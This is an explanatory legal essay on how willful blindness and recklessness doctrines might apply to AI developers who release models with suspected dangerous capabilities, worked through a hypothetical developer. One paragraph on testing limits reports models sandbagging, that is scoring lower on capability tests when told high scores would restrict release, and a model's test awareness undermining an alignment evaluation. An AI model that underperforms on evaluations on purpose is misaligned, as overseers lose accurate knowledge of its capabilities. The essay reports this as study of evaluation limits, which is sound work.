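# Willful Blindness and Recklessness Standards for Releasing AI Models with Known Dangerous Capabilities

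## Mental states in law and the decisions made before an AI model is released

The law considers a person's state of mind, including willful blindness and recklessness, when deciding whether to blame them for a harm and how severely. A person is willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A person is reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and take it without good reason. Courts developed both ideas in cases about drug couriers, dangerous drivers and the owners of savage dogs, and they are now relevant to companies that build AI models. Before a company releases a model (to the public, to selected customers or to its own staff), it often has some warning that the model has a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The company then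 has to decide how thoroughly to investigate and what to do about whatever it finds.

Few statutes directly govern the decision to release an AI model. American regulation of it is still so limited that Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects it to be governed mainly by ordinary tort law for now.

### The ladder of fault

The usual American reference for mental states (lawyers also say *mens rea*, "guilty mind") is section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published the Code in 1962 as a draft for state legislatures to copy, and it has no legal force. Its drafters wanted legislatures to drop words like "maliciously" and "wickedly" and choose among four defined terms instead. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the rejected words have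 no fixed meaning. Many states made the change. New Hampshire's version, *General Requirements of Culpability*, requires one of the four for every murder, felony and misdemeanor. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), an article in the Rutgers law review, describes these provisions as the Code's greatest influence on American criminal law. Congress never adopted the Code. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioner's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, most federal crimes require that the defendant acted "knowingly" or, in some regulatory fields, "willfully".

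A tenant dies of carbon monoxide poisoning in a flat with an old gas boiler. If the landlord blocked the flue to kill the tenant, she acted purposely, because the death was her "conscious object". If she blocked it to stop a draught and wished the tenant no harm, but was aware that the fumes were practically certain to kill, she acted knowingly.

Suppose instead that the landlord never touched the flue. An engineer told her that the boiler might leak, and she understood the warning but let the flat anyway to save the price of a repair. This may be recklessness, which the Code defines as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave in her situation. A landlord who never had the boiler inspected, and never thought about it, is at most negligent, even if the boiler is just as dangerous. The Code blames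 her for being unaware of a risk she should have recognized.

The landlord at the bottom of the ladder had a competent engineer service the boiler every year, but a sealed part failed without warning. She is not at fault, so she is liable for the death only where the law imposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The Code allows strict liability for minor offenses that it calls violations, and for crimes in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant not to require a guilty mind. Another landlord is harder to place on the ladder because she suspects the leak but sends the engineer away to avoid hearing about it. This is willful blindness, and the law treats her as if she knew about the leak.

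The Code also distinguishes knowing a fact from knowing a result, which is important when the defendant is a step removed from the harm. A person knows a fact if they are aware of it, and knows a result if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. A landlord can therefore know that a boiler leaks but be only reckless about whether the leak will kill a tenant. Each crime has its own required mental state. If a statute does not specify one, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. A more serious mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less serious one.

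### Crime and tort

One death can lead to two separate proceedings. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes to punish and deter conduct that society regards as blameworthy. The sanctions are fines, imprisonment and, rarely, death. According to Just Security, criminal law is mostly limited to people who acted deliberately, and generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable mental state, because these sanctions are so severe. Their severity is also why the prosecution must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. A company can be a defendant, though only its people can go to prison.

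In a tort case, the injured person or their family sues for compensation. They need only show that their claim is more likely true than not, a standard American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence and English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. A criminal acquittal does not prevent them from suing, because evidence that leaves a jury in reasonable doubt may still meet this lower standard.

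Most tort claims do not require a guilty mind because the court is deciding who should bear a loss that has already happened. In negligence, the most common claim, the court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. The landlord who forgot the boiler and the landlord who worried about it and did nothing both failed to take reasonable care, and both owe the family the same compensation. An ordinary lapse is enough, whereas the Code's definition of criminal negligence requires a gross one. State of mind still matters for intentional wrongs such as battery and fraud, and for punitive damages, which are money awarded beyond compensation to punish and deter.

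Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The stricter rules for defective products may apply too, but no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

### How a developer finds out what a model can do

A model's abilities emerge during training, when a program adjusts a vast number of numerical weights until the model's outputs match the desired ones. Developers don't write these abilities in individually, so they learn what a model can do when they test it, "and sometimes not even then", according to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). The paper quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2023 called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game". However, earlier models and partly trained versions usually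 give developers some hints.

A developer who suspects that a model has a dangerous capability can gather evidence by running a capability evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual steps. Evaluators list the ways the model could help cause harm, design proxy tasks as stand-ins for the harmful ones, and try hard to get the model to perform them. If the model succeeds, the developer responds, such as by holding it back until the risk has been dealt with. Many developers commit to such responses in a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and what they will do when a test shows danger. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

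Dangerous biological capabilities are hard to test directly because weapons treaties and national security law limit what researchers may try or publish. Volunteers instead work on harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. In an "uplift study", researchers estimate how much a model helps by comparing the results of a group that has it with those of a group that has, for example, only the internet.

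Developers then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its use, and restrict access. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model behave harmfully, shows how well these safeguards work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have bypassed biological and chemical filters by claiming to need the information for legitimate research or by using alternative terms.

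A developer can mislead itself if it measures only a model's abilities or only its willingness to use them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) therefore recommends testing every model twice, once in a version that refuses nothing and once with its safeguards on. If the unguarded version shows no dangerous ability, release may be safe even when the safeguards are weak, though the weakness is a warning for the next, stronger model. If the unguarded version shows a dangerous ability and the safeguards hold, the developer may be able to offer the model through an interface it controls, but should not release the weights. If the safeguards are weak and the ability is dangerous, the developer should not release the model in any form until the safeguards improve.

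Part of the release decision is how to release the model. In a closed release, users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. In an open release, anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and keep the modified model, and the developer cannot recall it. A middle option is to give vetted users access first, as Anthropic did in 2026 with a model that was unusually good at hacking.

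The evidence a developer has when it decides whether to release a model varies widely. In 2025, tests had typically not ruled out a dangerous capability, but had not confirmed one either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with heightened safeguards although testing had not definitively shown that the model reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company could not rule out that further testing would show this. OpenAI took the same precautionary approach with GPT-5's reasoning version. By June 2026, the evidence was firmer in at least one case. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card, the safety document for a model specialised in biology, reported that the model's biological and chemical evaluations had met the company's "High" threshold but stayed below "Critical".

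After a closed release, the developer can keep learning how people use the model. Automated systems and human reviewers look for suspicious requests, and the company can suspend an account or repair a weakness. All of this depends on records of use, and the developer has few of them after an open release because people run the model on their own machines.

### Why a careful test can miss a capability

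A successful test shows that a model can perform a task, but a failed one may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find a way to draw it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a hacking test on which GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the difficulty remains. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the method used to draw out a model's abilities on certain tasks mattered much more than the version of the model tested.

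Some models now also recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their release, a pattern known as sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being in a test that the evaluation group Apollo Research could not treat the results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Apollo was measuring how the model tends to behave rather than what it can do, so the sandbagging experiments bear more directly on dangerous capabilities. Those experiments took place under artificial conditions, and it is unclear how often models sandbag in ordinary pre-release testing.

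Test results are also only a proxy for what an attacker could do in practice. Early uplift studies in biology found little or no benefit from having a model, but they were small and their participants may not have been representative. A later study, using models without safeguards, found substantial help. It is still unclear how far an attacker would get, since equipment, materials and practical skill remain obstacles.

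Testing is still useful despite these limits. Barnett and Thiergart point out that, to assess misuse by humans, testers need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. Testers who have a version without safeguards and the means to retrain it can plausibly find more than an amateur could. They may not find more than a government could, and they lose most of their advantage once the weights are public. A positive result therefore shows that the capability exists, while a negative result makes it less likely, by an amount that depends on how hard the testers tried.

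### One developer, three choices

Suppose a company called Northfold is close to finishing its most capable model. Two of its staff biologists spend a week with an early version and find that it corrects mistakes in laboratory procedures that they would not expect a beginner to spot. They write to management that the finished model may give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, though they are not sure. Northfold's safety framework calls for a full evaluation before release, consisting of a six-week uplift study in which volunteers use a version of the model that refuses nothing. In all three variants, Northfold offers the model to the public through its own interface. Some months later, a user with little scientific training uses the model's help to carry out a biological attack that kills several people.

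In variant A, Northfold cancels the evaluation and releases the model on the planned date with the same safeguards as its previous model. Nobody at the company ever tests whether the biologists were right. The chief executive may have wanted to keep the launch date or may have preferred not to have the answer in writing, and the facts so far are consistent with either motive.

In variant B, Northfold runs the evaluation. Volunteers with the model complete far more of the stand-in tasks than volunteers with only the internet, and red-teamers get past the biology filter within days. The testers object in writing and ask for a delay until the safeguards are stronger. Management reads the objection and releases the model on schedule.

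In variant C, Northfold runs the evaluation, but the testers cannot tell whether the model gives real help. The company releases the model with a logging system that stores conversations about dangerous pathogens and flags suspicious ones for staff to read. Soon after the launch, an executive switches the logging off. The attacker's conversations pass through Northfold's servers, but no one at the company sees them.

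## Willful blindness: when avoiding knowledge counts as knowledge

In variant A, Northfold never finds out whether its biologists were right. If a crime or a civil claim requires proof that the company knew of the dangerous capability, its lawyers will argue that nobody can know the result of a test that was never run. The standard reply is willful blindness. Simons (2022) researched hundreds of recent decisions for *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* and reports that federal prosecutors have used the doctrine in cases of drug smuggling, health care fraud, money laundering and tax evasion.

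The best-known statement of the test comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a deep fryer patent. SEB held an American patent on its fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker owned by Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer made for sale abroad, without American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check its product for patent infringement but didn't tell him it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the fryer, and Pentalpha began supplying American retailers.

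SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing those retailers to infringe, a claim that requires knowledge of the infringement. Pentalpha lost by eight votes to one, although there was no direct evidence that it had known of the patent when it started selling. The Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if they subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The justices thought this too loose, since a known risk may be small and an indifferent person makes no effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha's conduct met the stricter test. Its chief executive held American patents and knew that goods made for overseas markets usually lack the markings. The justices could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to create "plausible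 deniability".

### The Model Penal Code and English versions

The modern American doctrine goes back to *United States v. Jewell*. A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell $100 to drive a car over the border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. Jewell knew about the compartment but testified that he did not know what was in it. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him if his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. Judge Browning (1976) upheld the conviction for a majority of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He argued that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things of which they are less than certain.

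Browning drew on section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, under which a person knows a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. Courts often call this the Code's version of willful blindness. Simons considers the label highly misleading, because the section does not mention avoidance. A developer who thinks a dangerous capability highly probable, and releases the model without a second thought, knows of the capability under the Code. The same developer is not willfully blind under the U.S. Supreme Court's test, because it did nothing to stay ignorant. The Code is more lenient to someone who weighs the evidence and sincerely concludes that there is no danger, since the Court's two requirements do not include that exception, though most recent jury instructions do.

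Anthony Kennedy wrote for the four of thirteen judges who dissented in *Jewell*. He objected that the jury had not been told to consider whether the defendant was aware of a high probability. He gave the example of a child in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. If the child carries it home without looking inside, he is innocent unless he thinks it probably contains drugs. Kennedy preferred the Code because it defines knowledge rather than replacing it with another state of mind. Thirty-five years later, dissenting alone in *Global-Tech*, he still maintained that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy.

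English courts had the idea first, around 1860. The authorities that Browning cites describe a person who shuts his eyes to an obvious means of knowledge. A classic illustration is an innkeeper who believes that his guests are gambling in the back room and arranges never to go in. Glanville Williams wrote that the law treats a person as knowing if he becomes suspicious and then deliberately does not inquire "because he wishes to remain in ignorance". An omission with that motive is therefore enough. Williams also limited the rule to cases where a court can almost say that the defendant actually knew, and both American courts quote him on this.

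### What counts as avoiding the truth

Nicholas Janis, a Chicago-area gambler, part-owned a small house that he let to members of a betting organisation, who took bets there by telephone. Prosecutors pointed out that he commuted along a main road near the house and could easily have driven past to see what was going on. In *United States v. Giovanetti*, Judge Posner (1990) held for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, that Janis had merely shown no curiosity, which did not count as avoidance. If the house had stood on the main road and he had changed his route for fear of what he would see, the jury could have treated him as knowing.

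Posner also accepted that avoidance could be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". He later dismissed that phrase as folk psychology in a 2015 case, recounted by Simons, about a man paid to smuggle cash into Mexico. He held that the man had no need to ask where the money came from, but added that failing to ask questions is sometimes a "violation of duty" and may then be equivalent to evasive action. Simons finds it troubling that a court might convict someone merely for deciding not to ask. The Supreme Court's requirement of "active efforts" seems to rule this out, but the Seventh Circuit has not clearly abandoned the idea.

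Courts also disagree about whether willful blindness requires a particular motive. In *Heredia*, a driver with drugs in her car claimed that she had become suspicious only on the highway, where it was unsafe to stop and look. She argued that the jury should convict only if she had stayed ignorant to have a defense later. The Ninth Circuit traced this requirement to another of Kennedy's dissents and declined to adopt it. *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, the circuit's current model jury instruction, requires only that the defendant was aware of a high probability that the relevant fact existed and deliberately avoided learning the truth. A judge may add that a person who failed to investigate out of concern for her safety did not act deliberately. The First Circuit, which includes Massachusetts, and the Eleventh Circuit appear to require that the defendant meant to avoid liability. An AI developer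 could therefore fare worse in California, a Ninth Circuit state, than in Massachusetts.

The defendant's purpose matters even where her motive is irrelevant. Simons finds that courts uniformly require the defendant to have acted in order to remain ignorant, and that merely knowing ignorance would follow is not enough. Northfold's chief executive has that purpose if she cancels the evaluation so that no report will exist. Her motive is her reason for not wanting a report, whether she fears prosecution or only bad publicity.

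### Whether an untested capability is a fact

Suppose a statute made it a crime to knowingly release a model that can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Northfold might argue that before anyone tests the model there is no fact to know, only a forecast about how a complicated system will behave. This matters because, as Simons notes, courts have applied willful blindness to existing facts, not to results such as a death.

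The argument is weaker than it looks, because when Northfold releases the finished model, it either can or cannot give a novice that help, whether or not anyone has checked. SEB's patent likewise existed before Pentalpha's lawyer searched for it. The biologists' memo was a forecast when they wrote it, since they had used an early version, but the legal test is what management believed at the time of release, when the model was complete. It is still a prediction that some user will kill people with the model, so a finding of willful blindness would not mean that Northfold knew anyone would die.

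Northfold could argue more plausibly that the fact is ill-defined. Whether a patent is in force has a definite answer, but a model's success at a task depends on the user's prompts and tools and on the safeguards around the model. A court would have to decide whether "can" refers to the model as released or to the version that refuses nothing, and how much help is substantial. Just Security suggests that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably protects developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge. That argument is weaker for Northfold because its own specialists identified the ability and the kind of user who would benefit.

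A person also cannot know something false. In variant A, the attack is strong evidence that the biologists were right. If they had been wrong, Northfold could not be guilty of knowingly releasing a dangerous model, however hard it had tried to avoid finding out. At most it might face a charge of attempt.

### How probable the danger must seem

Judges almost never tell juries what a "high probability" is. Simons is nearly certain that the Code's drafters meant more than 50%, and possibly a good deal more. Recklessness requires awareness of only a "substantial" risk, so a "high" probability must be greater. The official commentary also describes the Code as narrower than an Ohio provision that is satisfied when a fact is merely "probable".

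The requirement depends on how probable the defendant thought the fact was, not how probable a sensible person would have thought it. If Northfold's chief executive read the biologists' hesitant memo and thought they were probably right, the requirement is met. If she dismissed them as worriers and forgot about the memo, she may have been foolish, but under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

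Now suppose that she took the memo seriously and put the chance at 10%. She is probably outside the doctrine. Simons contrasts a courier who is almost certain that a package contains drugs with one who thinks there is a 20% chance, and treats the second as merely reckless. A 10% chance of giving strangers real help with a biological weapon is an appalling risk, but willful blindness depends only on the likelihood of the harm, not its scale. Recklessness takes account of both, so it is the easier charge here. The difference matters because developers are often in this position before release. In 2025, for example, Anthropic said that it could not rule out a dangerous capability in Claude Opus 4, but it did not say that the capability was more likely than not.

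The exception for people who actually believe otherwise is also a problem. Simons points out that someone who puts the chance of drugs in a package at 70% can hardly also believe that there are none, so if "high" means more than 50%, the exception would almost never apply. If a lower figure is enough, two executives could each put the chance of a dangerous capability at 40% and cancel the test to avoid the answer. One tells herself that the model is safe and comes to believe it, while the other reaches no conclusion. Only the second is willfully blind, though it is hard to see why she deserves more blame than the first.

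### Cancelled, narrowed, weakened and unplanned tests

Northfold's safety framework called for an evaluation before release, so cancelling it looks much like Janis changing his route. Someone has to order the cancellation, and Simons gives telling another person not to inquire as an example of an affirmative step. If the chief executive thought the biologists were probably right and cancelled the study to avoid having the answer in writing, variant A meets both of the U.S. Supreme Court's requirements.

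A developer that never planned an evaluation is closer to the real Janis, who did not turn down the side street. The Supreme Court's test probably does not cover such a developer. Williams's version could, if the developer did not investigate because it wanted to remain ignorant. Posner's remark about violations of duty could also apply, if some other rule required the developer to test. Uncomfortably, a company that promised to test and then backed out is more exposed to liability than a competitor that promised nothing.

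Northfold might instead have kept the evaluation and dropped the biology part. Whether that was willful blindness would then depend heavily on the timing. If management cut the biology part the week after the memo arrived, it removed the very question its staff had raised, which is good evidence that it meant to avoid the answer. If it had settled the scope months earlier, no one yet believed there was a high probability of a dangerous capability, so management could not have been trying to avoid confirming one.

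The last possibility is a study too weak to find anything. Northfold could recruit eight volunteers instead of eighty, or test only the version that refuses dangerous requests, and then announce that it had found no significant effect. If Northfold did this in bad faith, its conduct would be the closest of the four to that of Pentalpha, which commissioned a search, withheld the information that would have made it useful, and kept the reassuring letter. Bad faith is also hardest to prove here, because volunteers are scarce and honest researchers run small studies too. An executive who trusted the result may have actually believed that the model was safe, which is a defense under the Code and in most courts. Evidence that the testers had warned her the study could not detect the effect would make that belief much less credible.

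How easily a firm could have run the missing test also affects how deliberate its ignorance looks. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) suggests that a firm's failure to run a cheap, fast query that would have ended its ignorance may support a finding of willful blindness. An automated test that takes an afternoon fits this description better than Northfold's six-week study.

A prosecutor would probably argue in the alternative that Northfold actually knew, based on the biologists' memo. Kennedy observed in *Global-Tech* that facts that suggest willful blindness are often also evidence of actual knowledge. The Ninth Circuit lets a jury consider both, as long as it could rationally reject actual knowledge and still find deliberate avoidance. Posner would withhold the willful blindness instruction where the only choice is between knowledge and innocence. Northfold's case could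 support a finding of willful blindness, since the memo raised a suspicion and the cancelled study would have tested it.

### Whether the willfully blind are as blameworthy as those who know

Courts justify the doctrine by saying that people who avoid the truth are as culpable as people who know it. The legal scholar Alexander Sarch, whose work Simons discusses, holds that if two people commit the same act and differ only in how sure they are of the incriminating fact, the surer one is more to blame. A willfully blind person is less sure than a knowing one, so the two are equally culpable only if something about the avoidance adds enough blame to offset that difference.

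Simons describes willful blindness as recklessness with an extra element of culpability, which is a bad reason for staying ignorant. One way to test for that element is to ask whether the person would have gone ahead even with full knowledge. Variant B shows how this test would apply to Northfold's chief executive, who cancelled the study. If she would also have released the model over her testers' written objections, the missing result made no difference to her, and it seems fair to treat her as if she had read it. If a bad result would have led her to delay the launch, she was risking other people's lives but cared about the answer. The test is hard to apply because a court would have to decide what she would have done in a situation that never arose.

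Douglas Husak and Craig Callender argued in 1994 that the willfully blind are sometimes less culpable than those who know and sometimes more. They would require people who suspect the truth to take reasonable steps to learn it, but would punish those who fail to do so less than those who know. Under their definition, a person is willfully ignorant only if they have good reason to suspect the fact, pass up "reliable, quick, and ordinary measures" for checking it, and want to stay ignorant to escape blame. Northfold could argue that six weeks is not quick and that an uplift study may not be reliable. A prosecutor would answer that the study was ordinary by Northfold's own standards, since its framework called for one.

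Robin Charlow's 1992 definition is narrower still. The person must have very good information that the fact exists, almost believe it, and avoid learning more with the conscious purpose of escaping criminal liability. A hesitant memo based on a week's use of an early model would probably not be good enough information.

Sarch argues that prosecutors should have to prove that the defendant suspected the incriminating fact and breached a duty to inform themselves before acting. This duty explains why some chosen ignorance is blameless, as when a parent decides not to look into an adult child's suspicious package for fear of damaging a recently repaired relationship. Deborah Hellman similarly argues that a lawyer who has doubts about a client's planned testimony but does not investigate them, out of professional obligation, should not count as willfully blind. In *Global-Tech*, Kennedy relied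 on her work to argue that the moral question is difficult and belongs to legislatures.

Sarch's account suits AI developers better than one based only on a desire to stay ignorant. A company about to release a powerful model to the public after its own specialists have raised an alarm has a strong moral obligation to investigate, and few outsiders can investigate on its behalf. But the account leaves open how much investigation is enough. If the duty required every test that might reveal a danger, no developer could meet it.

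Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but thinks courts apply it so badly that they should narrow it or suspend it until research shows that juries can apply it accurately and fairly. Many jury instructions omit the rule that recklessness is insufficient. One instruction, which an appeals court upheld in 2018, allowed a conviction for "deliberate disregard" of a highly probable fact, which is close to the Code's definition of recklessness. Appeals courts often find such errors but almost never overturn the conviction. A developer that had merely taken a serious risk could therefore be treated as having known, depending on the trial judge's wording.

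### A test skipped for lack of time

Suppose Northfold's chief executive thinks there is a 70% chance that the biologists are right. She cancels the study because it would take six weeks and a competitor is about to launch. She would gladly have the answer if getting it caused no delay.

Under the Code, she already knows of the capability, because she is aware of a high probability that it exists and does not believe otherwise. Her reason for cancelling is therefore irrelevant. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test, she is probably not willfully blind, because her ignorance was a side effect of cancelling, not its purpose. She also falls outside the definitions of Charlow and of Husak and Callender, since she had no wish to remain ignorant. In *Heredia*, the Ninth Circuit excused people who fail to investigate because of coercion, an emergency or the lack of a real choice. A launch date is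 none of these, but she would need the excuse only if her purpose was to avoid the truth.

Sarch's approach is less forgiving, because a person can breach a duty to inform themselves without wanting to be ignorant. How much blame they deserve would depend on how good their reason was for not finding out. Simons cites Sarch's example of a drug manufacturer that declines to study a risk to a few patients because the delay would deprive many others of a valuable treatment. Sarch considers that decision nearly justified even if it is wrong, and so less culpable than selling the drug knowing it will harm those few. Northfold could make the same case if its model were urgently needed, for example to find treatments during an epidemic, but being first to market is a much weaker reason.

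An executive's cancellation email may not show whether the reason was lack of time or a wish to avoid the answer. Pentalpha's chief executive could not give an innocent reason for keeping his lawyer uninformed, which made it easy to infer a guilty one. Northfold can point to a launch date, and in a criminal trial the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that this was a pretext.

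## Recklessness: releasing a model despite a known risk

In variant B, Northfold's management reads the bad test results and releases the model anyway. Willful blindness does not apply because management did not avoid learning the truth. Northfold knows what the model can do, but it does not know that anyone will die, because a death is far from practically certain. A prosecutor seeking to hold the company responsible for the deaths would probably charge a crime of recklessness, such as manslaughter.

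### The criminal test

The *Model Penal Code* defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where doing so is a "gross deviation" from law-abiding conduct. Jurors judge the deviation in light of the defendant's purpose and the circumstances the defendant knew about. In a manslaughter case, the risk must be one of death, so awareness that someone might get hurt is not enough.

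A defendant can be reckless without agreeing that the risk was unjustifiable. Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, finds it fairly clear from the official commentary that awareness of a substantial risk is enough. If Northfold's chief executive sincerely believed that beating a competitor was worth endangering strangers, jurors who disagreed could still find her reckless.

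Jurors would have little guidance. They have to weigh everything and decide whether the conduct "should be condemned". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's reporter, who conceded that any statement of this final value judgment begs the question. Robinson, in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, objects that definitions of this kind never specify which risks the law prohibits. Developers have reason to make the same complaint, since the Code doesn't set out how likely a disaster must be before releasing a model becomes a crime.

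### The tort test

Civil courts often turn to the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law. Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets two requirements for recklessness. First, the person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in the same situation. Second, the burdens of a precaution must be "so slight relative to the magnitude of the risk" that failing to take it shows indifference. *The Wreckage of Recklessness* (2008), a law review article, quotes this definition from the 2005 draft.

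To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, suppose Northfold's management accepts its testers' estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone will use the model to start an outbreak that kills 10,000 people. Stronger safeguards would take eight weeks to build and cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the probability by the deaths gives ten expected deaths without the delay and one with it, so the delay saves nine lives on average.

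If the delay costs $900 million in lost profits and lost benefits to users, Northfold would be paying $100 million for each expected life saved. Few jurors would call that burden slight. If the delay costs $9 million, Northfold would be paying $1 million per life, and refusing to do so looks much more like indifference. At some costs between these figures, Northfold may be negligent, because the precaution was worth its cost, but not reckless.

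*The Wreckage of Recklessness* doubts that courts will widely adopt this approach. Under it, a person who creates a small risk and fails to take a very cheap precaution could count as reckless, although such conduct may be wasteful rather than immoral. Henderson and Twerski, two critics it cites, would also require a minimum level of absolute risk.

Many state courts have looked mainly at how probable the harm was, but they disagree about how probable it must be. Some have required near-certain harm, while others have accepted knowledge that the conduct "could cause" harm. Massachusetts jurors must find that serious injury or death was highly likely. Under that standard, a developer that took a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing thousands would not be reckless in tort, even though a criminal jury in another state might convict it of manslaughter.

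### Whether the developer must be aware of the risk

A legal test is subjective if it depends on what the defendant actually thought, and objective if it depends on what a reasonable person would have thought. The leading American discussion of the difference is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender prisoner, alleged that officials had placed her in the general population of a violent penitentiary, where another inmate beat and raped her. The Court had to define "deliberate indifference", the mental state that makes a failure to protect prisoners unconstitutional.

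They chose the subjective recklessness of criminal law. An official is liable only if he knows, not merely should have known, that inmates face a substantial risk of serious harm and fails to take reasonable measures against it. However, if the risk was obvious, jurors may infer that he knew of it, and it is no defense that he did not know which inmate would attack. By analogy, Northfold's management would not need to know which of its users was planning an attack. Some lower courts struggled for decades to apply the ruling, and Newsom (2024), writing for the full Eleventh Circuit, reaffirmed that a plaintiff must prove criminal-law recklessness. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) says that English criminal law has also settled on a subjective test.

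Civil recklessness, unlike criminal recklessness, may not require the defendant to have recognised the danger. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a case about an insurer's duties under a consumer credit statute, the Supreme Court described a "high risk of harm, objectively assessed" as the essence of recklessness at common law. However, *The Wreckage of Recklessness* notes that most state decisions seem to require the defendant to have recognised the danger. The Restatement falls in between, requiring the defendant to at least know the facts that make the risk obvious. An executive who read the test results but never understood what they meant could therefore be reckless under the Restatement, but would be at most negligent in a criminal trial if jurors believed her.

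An executive who understands the warning but thinks the danger is tiny is a harder case, and Simons finds that courts have reached different results for such defendants. In one New York case, a man who believed he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab him harmlessly put three knives and a hatchet into his victim's chest. The state's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of negligent homicide instead of manslaughter. A Texas court upheld a manslaughter verdict against a man who drew a loaded gun in a quick-draw game, and the court apparently did not consider whether he thought the risk was minimal. Northfold's chief executive could argue, as in the New York case, that she believed the danger was tiny, but her own testers had just told her in writing that it was not.

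The warning also has to be reasonably specific. *The Wreckage of Recklessness* describes a driver who knew that a tire had a hole in it but not that its internal steel belts had failed. The court held that this knowledge was not enough to show recklessness for punitive damages. Almost every driver knows that distraction can kill, and Simons points out that if such general knowledge were enough, many or most cases of negligence would become cases of recklessness. A developer who knows only that criminals sometimes misuse AI has the same kind of general knowledge, whereas Northfold had evidence about a specific model, a specific kind of weapon and a specific filter that did not work.

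### Whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of mass death is substantial

Nathan Hall, a former ski racer, was skiing down Vail mountain when he flew off a knoll and killed another skier. Two lower courts refused to let prosecutors try him for reckless manslaughter. The second reasoned that a risk of death is substantial only if death is more likely than not. In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court rejected that rule and sent him to trial. It held that courts must consider both the likelihood of the harm and its magnitude. If someone loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger, the risk is substantial even though the chance of death is at most one in six.

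The decision helps a prosecutor in variant B, but it involved a one-in-six risk, far higher than the one-in-a-thousand risk in variant B. Simons sets out two ways to read the Code. On the first, "substantial" is a fixed threshold, for example 5%, regardless of how grave the harm is or how weak the excuse. Northfold's release would then fall below the threshold even if the outbreak could kill millions. On the second, a smaller chance is enough when the harm is graver or the excuse weaker. A footnote in the official commentary supports the second reading, since it accepts that less substantial risks might suffice where there is "no pretense of any justification". Simons suggests that legislatures could drop the word "substantial" and let jurors judge whether the risk was justified.

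Courts readily find drunk drivers reckless, even though the probability of injury on any one trip is very small. *The Wreckage of Recklessness* puts it at roughly 0.03%, or 3 injuries per 10,000 trips, by dividing the 254,000 people injured each year in American crashes involving alcohol by an estimated 809 million to one billion trips that people made within two hours of drinking. This figure probably understates the danger of driving drunk, since it includes trips by people who had only one drink. Even so, Northfold's 1-in-1,000 chance is about three times as high, and the harm is thousands of deaths instead of one injury.

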